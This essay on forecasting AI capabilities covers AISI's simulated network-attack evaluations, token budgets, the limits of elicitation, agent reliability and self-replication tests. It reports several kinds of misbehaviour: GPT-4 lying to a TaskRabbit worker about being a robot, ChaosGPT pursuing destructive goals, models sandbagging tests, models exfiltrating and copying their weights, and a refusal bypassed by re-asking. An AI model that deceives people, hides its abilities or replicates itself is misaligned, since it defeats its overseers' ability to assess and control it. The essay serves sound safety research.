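Real attacks require many skills in sequence, which short exercises don't test. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move from section to section and take over the whole network. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

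The network is easier to attack than a well-run real one because its builders included a path to the end, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes that a model that reaches the end can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, but might not succeed against well-defended ones.

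Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared models released over 18 months in the first study of the network, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. The operator had to pay for the extra tokens but needed no extra skill to get this gain.

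Finishing the attack took both a better model and a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which cost about $25 at Opus 4.6 prices and about $130 at Mythos Preview prices. A tester who stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens, AISI's standard limit for its shorter tasks, would have missed an attack that any small criminal group could afford.

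| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps with 100 million tokens | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Other developers caught up quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, and later reported three. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Ten runs are too few to be sure that six is a real improvement on three, but the newer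 version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to complete.

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with AISI, and updated it in August. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the attack. The best two did so in six and seven of ten runs, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 finished once, making it the first open-weight model known to have done so.

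AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted path. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on this network is above about 78%. Less than eight months earlier, no model was known to have finished the easier network.

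### Spending more or waiting for the next model

On the 32-step attack, a tenfold increase in the token budget, to 100 million, took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 16. Mythos Preview, released two months later, got another six steps with the same budget. Two months of model development therefore brought about the same gain as the tenfold increase in budget.

The pattern was similar for an earlier pair of models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which implies that Opus 4.5 completed about 11 steps with 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, completed nearly as many with 10 million. Running Opus 4.5 with ten times as many tokens in November would therefore have shown roughly what Opus 4.6 could do in February.

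Completing the attack with Opus 4.6 just by buying more tokens would have been expensive. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85. If each further tenfold increase in tokens had added six steps, an average of 32 steps would have needed about 460 times as many tokens, or roughly $39,000 a run. Even that may be too low, because some models stop improving, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on this network before it had used its whole budget. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a full run cost about $425. Three in ten runs succeeded, so each completed attack cost about $1,400.

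A larger token budget has helped more on shorter security tasks. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon AISI measures at an 80% success rate from about two hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. AISI had found that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, it would take about 13 months for a new model to do with the smaller budget what the current one did with the larger one.

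The actual wait was probably shorter, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI's task lengths are also uncertain, because experts estimated many of them instead of timing people doing the tasks.

More tokens also can't make up for everything a model lacks. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it takes a human, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. Twenty times as many tokens should therefore be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The time horizon grew only sevenfold, so the model failed many of the longer tasks despite having enough tokens.

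Newer models generally gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so the trend in horizons across models released in the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours when AISI gave it the larger limit. Tests with small budgets therefore underestimate both how capable frontier models are and how fast they are improving.

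### Enhancements as extra training compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a common scale. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods for selecting the best of several answers, and training on generated data. Because improvements on different tests aren't directly comparable, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

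The conversion requires knowing how scores rise with training compute. If a model trained with compute C scores P(C), and an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with C₀ to P∗, then

compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀, where P(C₁) = P∗.

Suppose that ten times more training compute raises a model's score from 40 to 60, and that a tool raises it from 40 to 54. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the tool improves the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(14/20), or about five.

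Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Other methods needed no extra training but used more compute for each answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) used extra compute for both. It had a small model write 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem and trained a second model to choose among them. The small model then did slightly better than one about thirty times its size.

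Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the gains they report apply only to the tests used to measure them. An enhancement that gives a twentyfold gain on arithmetic might give none in conversation. We also can't multiply the gains from several methods together, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

Developers have since built many of these methods into their models. Reasoning models write out their steps without a special prompt, and companies train them to use tools. Some researchers conclude that little extra capability remains to be extracted. Reinforcement learning has already brought out much of what was easy to reach, at least on tasks with an automatic checker. Companies also replace their best models every few months, so by the time someone has built a scaffold for one model, a newer one may do as well without it. By one informal estimate, made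 when GPT-5 was the newest model, spending as much on inference as a human worker would earn, or far more, might reveal capabilities 6 to 12 months early.

AISI's results are compatible with that estimate. Raising the budget tenfold was worth two or three months on the 32-step attack, and raising it twentyfold was worth up to 13 months on shorter tasks. But these budgets were far below human wages. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while 14 hours of an engineer's time would cost $1,680 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. Nobody has tested how much further a model would get on these tasks if spending matched an engineer's wages.

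Models are replaced so quickly that we may not find out everything they can do. Researchers spent years finding new uses for BERT, a language model from 2018, but no recent model has had that kind of attention before a better one arrived. Most of what we know about the effect of extra budgets comes from simple scaffolds that evaluators apply to every task in the same way. We know much less about what a dedicated team could get from a current model by spending several years on fine-tuning and custom tools. This gap matters little for a forecast of the next year, because new models will probably arrive first. It matters more for open-weight models, which people can keep improving for as long as they like, and it would matter a great deal if governments stopped the training of new models.

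### How close is a model that fails?

For twenty months, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, every model's rate of finished attacks on AISI's network would have been zero. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 16 over that period, so counting steps gave a warning that the success rate did not. Success on a long task can also rise suddenly when each step gets only a little more reliable. If a model has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, raising that chance from 90% to 96% raises its chance of finishing the task from 3% to 27%.

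Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned such partial progress into an estimated success rate. In their milestone method, testers split a task into stages and start the model at each stage from a correct solution of the earlier ones. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is then

p = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the success rate at stage i. With five stages and a 20% chance at each, p is 0.032%. Direct measurement would require thousands of full runs to see even one success, while a few dozen runs per stage give a usable estimate.

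Their second method measures how much human help the model needs. At each step the model proposes N actions, and an expert selects the best. Choosing from eight actions counts as three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If the expert supplies ten bits over a whole run, this suggests that the model would have made the same choices by luck about once in 1,024 attempts. At $2 per attempt, one success without the expert would, by this estimate, cost about $2,000.

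*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) checked both methods against real success rates. The estimates varied less than direct counts did, but they were biased. The milestone method's estimates were too low on many realistic tasks, partly because it assumes that a model follows the testers' stages, while a real agent may find another route. The estimates based on an expert's choices were too low on every task, and by a wider margin. That method divides the estimated chance by N at every choice, as if only one of the N actions could have worked. If six of eight actions would have worked, the model needed far less help than the three bits the method assumes.

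Both errors make a failing model look further from success than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look closer. Forecasters should treat these estimates as underestimates of what the model can do. Comparing two models, or the same model a few months apart, is safer because part of the bias may cancel out.

Milestone counts can mislead in another way when one stage is much harder than the rest. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's network, then stalled. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's 16, but completed the whole network in one of its ten runs. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress such as reproducing a crash. The model scored 32% without writing a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models wrote complete exploits for about 20.

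### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Testers have no principled way to know whether they have found the best scaffold, prompt or training method, and a model that fails with one might succeed with another. OpenAI tripled its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, and Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%.

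The problem is less severe for misuse by people than for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. To judge misuse, testers only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. They can have advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version that doesn't refuse. Barnett and Thiergart think this could be enough to outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. The advantage disappears once the weights are public. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, AISI got around this just by asking again.

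A system acting for itself might use abilities that no tester had discovered, or deliberately do badly on a test. Fine-tuning on correct answers can counter deliberate failure, but only where people know the correct answers, so it can't draw out a way of attacking software that no human has thought of.

The argument is strictly right, but forecasters don't need proof. If several teams try different scaffolds and large budgets and the success rate stays at zero, the model is less likely to have the capability. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, as it was for all ten models on AISI's short security tasks, the score clearly understates what the model can do. A plateau is better evidence of a limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that performance might rise again with a different scaffold. AISI is now trying to define minimum informative budgets, above which more compute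 no longer lets a model solve new tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that weaker forms of a dangerous capability will always appear first and give enough warning. The weaker and dangerous forms might both arrive in the same new model, or between two rounds of testing. On AISI's network, partial progress appeared well over a year before the first complete attack. Zero Energy is closer to the case Barnett and Thiergart worry about, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did.

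### Allowing for gains after the test

Because tests underestimate what people will later get from a model, developers need a safety margin. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical one. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better methods, and set its warning level so that a model would still not be dangerous after a sixfold increase. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues found that most single enhancements improved performance as much as at least a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, so one good scaffold could have used up the whole margin.

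Later frameworks rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker would achieve. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also revised in 2025, sets alert thresholds intended to flag models that might become dangerous before the next test. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a safety margin that covers both weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment. Relying on judgement is more flexible than using a fixed multiple, but outsiders can less easily check whether the allowance is large enough.

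One way to set the margin is by how fast token prices are falling. If the price falls tenfold a year, a group that can afford 10 million tokens today will be able to afford 100 million in a year. A tester who spends ten times an attacker's present budget can therefore see what that attacker could do with the same model next year. The margin has to be larger than tenfold, though, because this test can't show what newer models will add.

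In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier makes the general case for spending this money early. Testing the newest capabilities thoroughly is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year, but prices fall so quickly that the results show what many people will soon be able to afford.

Tokens for security tests cost much less than Cottier's millions. AISI has 96 short tasks, and five attempts at each, at $10 per attempt, would cost about $4,800. Ten full runs on the 32-step network would add $850 at Opus 4.6 prices. Even with a model five times as expensive, both sets of tests would cost under $30,000. Building the networks and timing human experts probably costs more. Cottier's millions would be enough to run these tests with far larger budgets and to cover fields where people have to judge the answers.

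A company can also act on a forecast before any test shows the capability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for proof, which is valuable when a capability can go from absent to reliable between two models. But outsiders can check a forecast like this one only if the company shares the internal evidence behind it, whereas they can rerun a test themselves.

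## Autonomous agents: why reliability took longer

A program that searches for exploits can discard a thousand failed attempts with little loss. An agent that acts on someone's behalf has to succeed nearly every time, because mistakes such as booking the wrong flight affect the user directly. The first demonstrations of such agents came in the spring of 2023. Two years later, Cotra and Narayanan were still discussing a dependable shopping agent as a hypothetical.

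### The demonstrations of 2023

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. ARC examined whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down, and concluded that it could not do this on its own.

One exchange from the test became far more famous than that conclusion. As Boing Boing (2023) retold it, the model messaged a freelancer on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

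A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the web browser for it. The exchange showed that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie when one was useful, but not that it would have come up with the idea of hiring someone or managed the practical steps on its own. Nor can the exchange be used to estimate how often GPT-4 would succeed without help.

About two weeks after GPT-4's release, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the model broke it into smaller tasks, chose an action such as a web search, read the result and chose again. Auto-GPT became one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users soon found that it often repeated the same steps and ran up a bill without finishing anything.

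An anonymous user gave a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity and gaining power. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, took notes on a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. None of this brought it closer to a weapon than an ordinary web search would have. Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT showed that a model could keep choosing its next action without a person, but they did not achieve the goals their users had set, even inefficiently.

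GPT-4 nevertheless led many people to predict that agents would arrive very soon. Narayanan recalled that "everyone thought we'd have these agents within a week", because they saw agents purely as a capability problem. Narayanan is a sceptic and was exaggerating two years later, but his recollection fits the excitement over Auto-GPT.

ARC's own researchers were more careful. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four simple agents 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but got partway through some harder ones. The researchers warned that the next generation of models, or existing models with light further training, might do much better. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes how an outside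 programmer got similar results with a separately written agent, which makes it less likely that a badly built scaffold caused the failures.

These skills changed little over the next year. OpenAI had GPT-4o attempt tasks such as installing an open-weight model on a rented server, and it failed all 100 trials, although it completed some steps. If the trials were independent, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about 3%.

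Agents did improve on software tasks. METR later estimated GPT-4's 50% time horizon at about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, from February 2025, at about 50 minutes. Even this tenfold rise overstates the progress, because most of it covered a range in which longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from half an hour to five hours was much harder.

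### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is 0.37. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 90% of the time.

Ord proposed a continuous version of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, with the length of the task measured by how long a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

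S(t) = 2^(−t / h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

T(p) = h · log₂(1 / p).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times it. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete 3.2-hour tasks 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

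To complete the original ten-hour task 99% of the time, the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 690 hours, which is 69 times as long. That is about six doublings, which would take two years if horizons double every four months and three and a half years if they double every seven. An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore be impressive in a demonstration and still be years away from being a useful product.

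The same arithmetic implies that the agent must make 69 times fewer fatal errors. It could do this by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing 98.6% of the mistakes that now ruin its work.

### Ord's model against METR's measurements

METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80%, so we can check the predicted ratio of 0.32. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post that collected METR's results. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's (2026) technical note on its own methods.

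| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3.9 h | a little over 1 h | about 0.1 |

All three models fell short of the prediction. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis added a second parameter, k, so that

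S(t) = 2^(−(t / h)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37.

With a lower k, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. High reliability also takes longer to reach, because the number of horizon doublings needed grows by a factor of 1/k. The table shows how long it would take to reach high reliability on a ten-hour task that agents now complete half the time, if horizons double every four months.

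| Success rate wanted | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 7 months | 2.7 doublings, 11 months |
| 95% | 3.8 doublings, 15 months | 6.3 doublings, 25 months |
| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 24 months | 10.2 doublings, 41 months |

The 99% figures are the least certain. With k at 0.6, this agent's 99% horizon would be about half a minute, compared with almost nine minutes under a constant failure rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the one with k, yet their predicted 99% horizons differ twentyfold.

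The shortfall at 80% may also be partly an artefact. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten METR's fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Errors in estimated task length also inflate the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Correcting for both might remove much of the gap between the measurements and Ord's first model.

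### Unreliable, or reliable at only some tasks

METR found that agents are partly erratic and partly limited to certain tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

This mixture makes the falling failure rate ambiguous. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 20 hours on easy ones. Among long tasks, almost all the successes come from easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish a failure rate that falls within each task from a mixture of constant ones. Even a failure rate that rises during each task could produce the same curve.

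Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of the apparent unreliability is therefore a consistent inability to do particular tasks. A company can still build a dependable product from the tasks its agent always completes if it can identify them in advance.

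Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when it is part of a longer job. In four experiments, two open-weight models did the same first steps less accurately when the whole job had twice as many steps. The longer lists they had to work from seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. If this holds for other work, a developer who extrapolates from an agent's error rate on short tasks will be too optimistic about long ones.

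### Can reliability arrive suddenly?

Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what agents can sometimes do and what they can do dependably. He lists it among about half a dozen barriers to useful agents, along with cost, a poor grasp of context and prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email. He expects agents to learn to handle unusual cases largely through deployment, which is slow because failures take time to collect and people are reluctant to let an unfinished system make mistakes that affect them.

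Cotra thinks this gets the cause wrong. She argues that models are already superhuman at some skills, such as parts of coding, but below human level at noticing and correcting their own errors and at learning from few examples. Once these skills reach human level, she expects agents to use them to become reliable at everything else, so developers won't need to remove errors one application at a time. She thinks training on simulated work might achieve this with far less real-world experience.

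The arithmetic of compounding error fits both accounts. An agent that learns to catch 98.6% of its fatal mistakes improves as much as one that makes 69 times fewer of them, and it might learn this in a single training run. But if the missing knowledge is local, such as which supplier a customer distrusts, the agent may have no way to tell that it has made a mistake. Narayanan told Cotra that he thought a long wait was most likely, but "not logically required".

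They also disagreed about what slow progress in consumer products would mean. Cotra expected companies to put little effort into a personal assistant because it would become much easier to build after AI had sped up AI research. On that view, the lack of a good assistant is weak evidence that models can't become reliable. Narayanan thought companies had been forced to put more effort into products than they wanted to.

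### Measuring reliability separately

Narayanan told Cotra that his group was trying to measure reliability as a separate dimension from capability. The results appeared in February 2026, when Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), compared 14 models on two benchmarks, one of questions for a general assistant and one of simulated customer service. They used twelve measures, which they grouped under four headings:

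- consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it still succeeds after small changes to the instructions or the environment
- predictability: whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail
- safety: how much harm its failures do

Researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports Narayanan's claim that an agent can be capable without being reliable. An agent with 80% accuracy that fails without warning, and sometimes deletes a customer's order, is less useful than one with 75% accuracy that asks for help when unsure.

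Consistency must eventually improve as accuracy does, though. If an agent completes a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99. An agent that averages 99% on a benchmark must therefore be consistent on it. The other three qualities have no such link to accuracy, because an agent that rarely fails can still fail unpredictably and badly.

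The comparison covers models available by early 2026, so later ones may have broken the pattern. It also doesn't show whether reliability comes from deployment or from a general skill at noticing errors. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar models with different amounts of real-world experience.

### A working week, but only for some work

Progress on software tasks soon exceeded Cotra's expectations. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative because METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take the exact number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

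The estimates were so uncertain because METR was running out of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and it later warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasters can trust the estimated rate of progress more than the horizons themselves.

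In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the six doublings from 50% to 99% reliability would take about 22 months.

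If a working week is 40 hours, the 50% horizon has grown almost 500-fold since GPT-4. On Ord's simple model, this means the rate of fatal errors per hour of human work has fallen by the same factor. Most of this improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, and it didn't take years of deployment for each kind of task. Cotra's account has therefore held up better for software.

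The gains carried over poorly to work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had six models attempt real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

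OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents at work inside a company. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

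If we treat these as three-hour tasks and apply Ord's original model, the 50% horizon rose from about 1.4 hours to 2.7 hours in seven months. That is a doubling time of about seven and a half months, twice as long as on METR's tasks. But the mix of tasks may have changed. Cotra had described how, once AI can fix one kind of software fault, people use it for every fault of that kind, so the faults that remain are the ones it can't fix. If OpenAI's researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

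In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, used METR's data to argue that the chart misleads. He extrapolated METR's results to newer models and got 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI observed internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google did. His comparison with the best model available in September implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

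However, an 80% horizon is a harsh measure for real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers assign are impossible or too vaguely described, no agent can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is less affected by this problem, and it suggests that agents are useful for a lot of research work that someone checks afterwards, but not yet dependable enough to do it unsupervised.

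### Narayanan's test of a usable assistant

In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react if a fairly general assistant that could send emails and book flights appeared in 2025 or 2026 and worked well enough that he would want to use it. He said that would be "a big shift". If developers overcame all the barriers within one or two years, even for one application, he said he would want to understand how and would significantly change his evaluation.

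Products that roughly fit this description now exist. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time. Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

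Dots appeared 17 months after the conversation, within the period Narayanan had named. Cost is no longer much of a barrier either, since most households in rich countries can afford a $20 subscription. The most important part of his test is whether the agents work well enough, and sales figures don't measure that. Ten million accounts show that people want such an assistant, but not how many still use it or trust it to make a purchase they haven't checked. A persuasive test would measure the share of errands the agents complete correctly, the damage their failures cause, and how often a malicious email can take control of them.

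The assistants therefore meet Narayanan's criterion for capability and availability, but their reliability is unproven. His own reliability study came out seven months before Dots, so it doesn't show how reliable these products are. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on that study with him, commented on METR's new results in November. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

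### Self-replication

ARC originally asked whether GPT-4 could survive and copy itself without human help. Narayanan told Cotra that developers should assume every model can do this, partly as a precaution, because safety measures that rely on it being difficult will fail abruptly if it turns out to be easy. He would rather see weak models spread first so that people can build up defences.

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs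 that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

A model can earn those scores while failing most of its attempts. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of only about 7% per attempt, and a model has to complete several such tasks in a row to replicate fully. But performance rose quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% for the two best models in 2025.

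These results predate the models that took over AISI's simulated corporate networks in 2026. Better hacking skills could make some of the remaining obstacles matter less, since an agent that can break into a poorly defended server doesn't have to pass an identity check to rent one. Completing the steps separately still doesn't prove that a model could complete the whole sequence against real defenders, who would try to find and delete the copies.

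Self-replication also requires much less reliability than a personal assistant does. Suppose an agent copies itself successfully only 20% of the time but can make ten attempts before someone shuts it down. It leaves two working copies on average, and if each copy does the same, the number doubles every generation. An assistant with a 20% success rate would be useless, but these copies would still multiply unless defenders limited each one to five attempts or fewer.

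## Self-driving cars and other technologies that were slow to follow

A car carrying passengers must almost never fail, whereas software that copies itself can spread even if most of its attempts fail. In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself most of the way. A program called RALPH located the road in video images and turned the wheel. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* puts the self-steered distance at 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. Another 25 years passed before the public could order a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

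The 98% figure leaves out a lot of human help. Carnegie Mellon University's page about the vehicle, *Navlab 5*, notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. A person therefore had to watch the road for the whole trip, and the drive showed only that a computer could steer, mostly on highways.

### Races, forecasts and the first service

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later organised three races for cars with no one inside. In March 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six finished a 60-mile course on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which later became the company Waymo.

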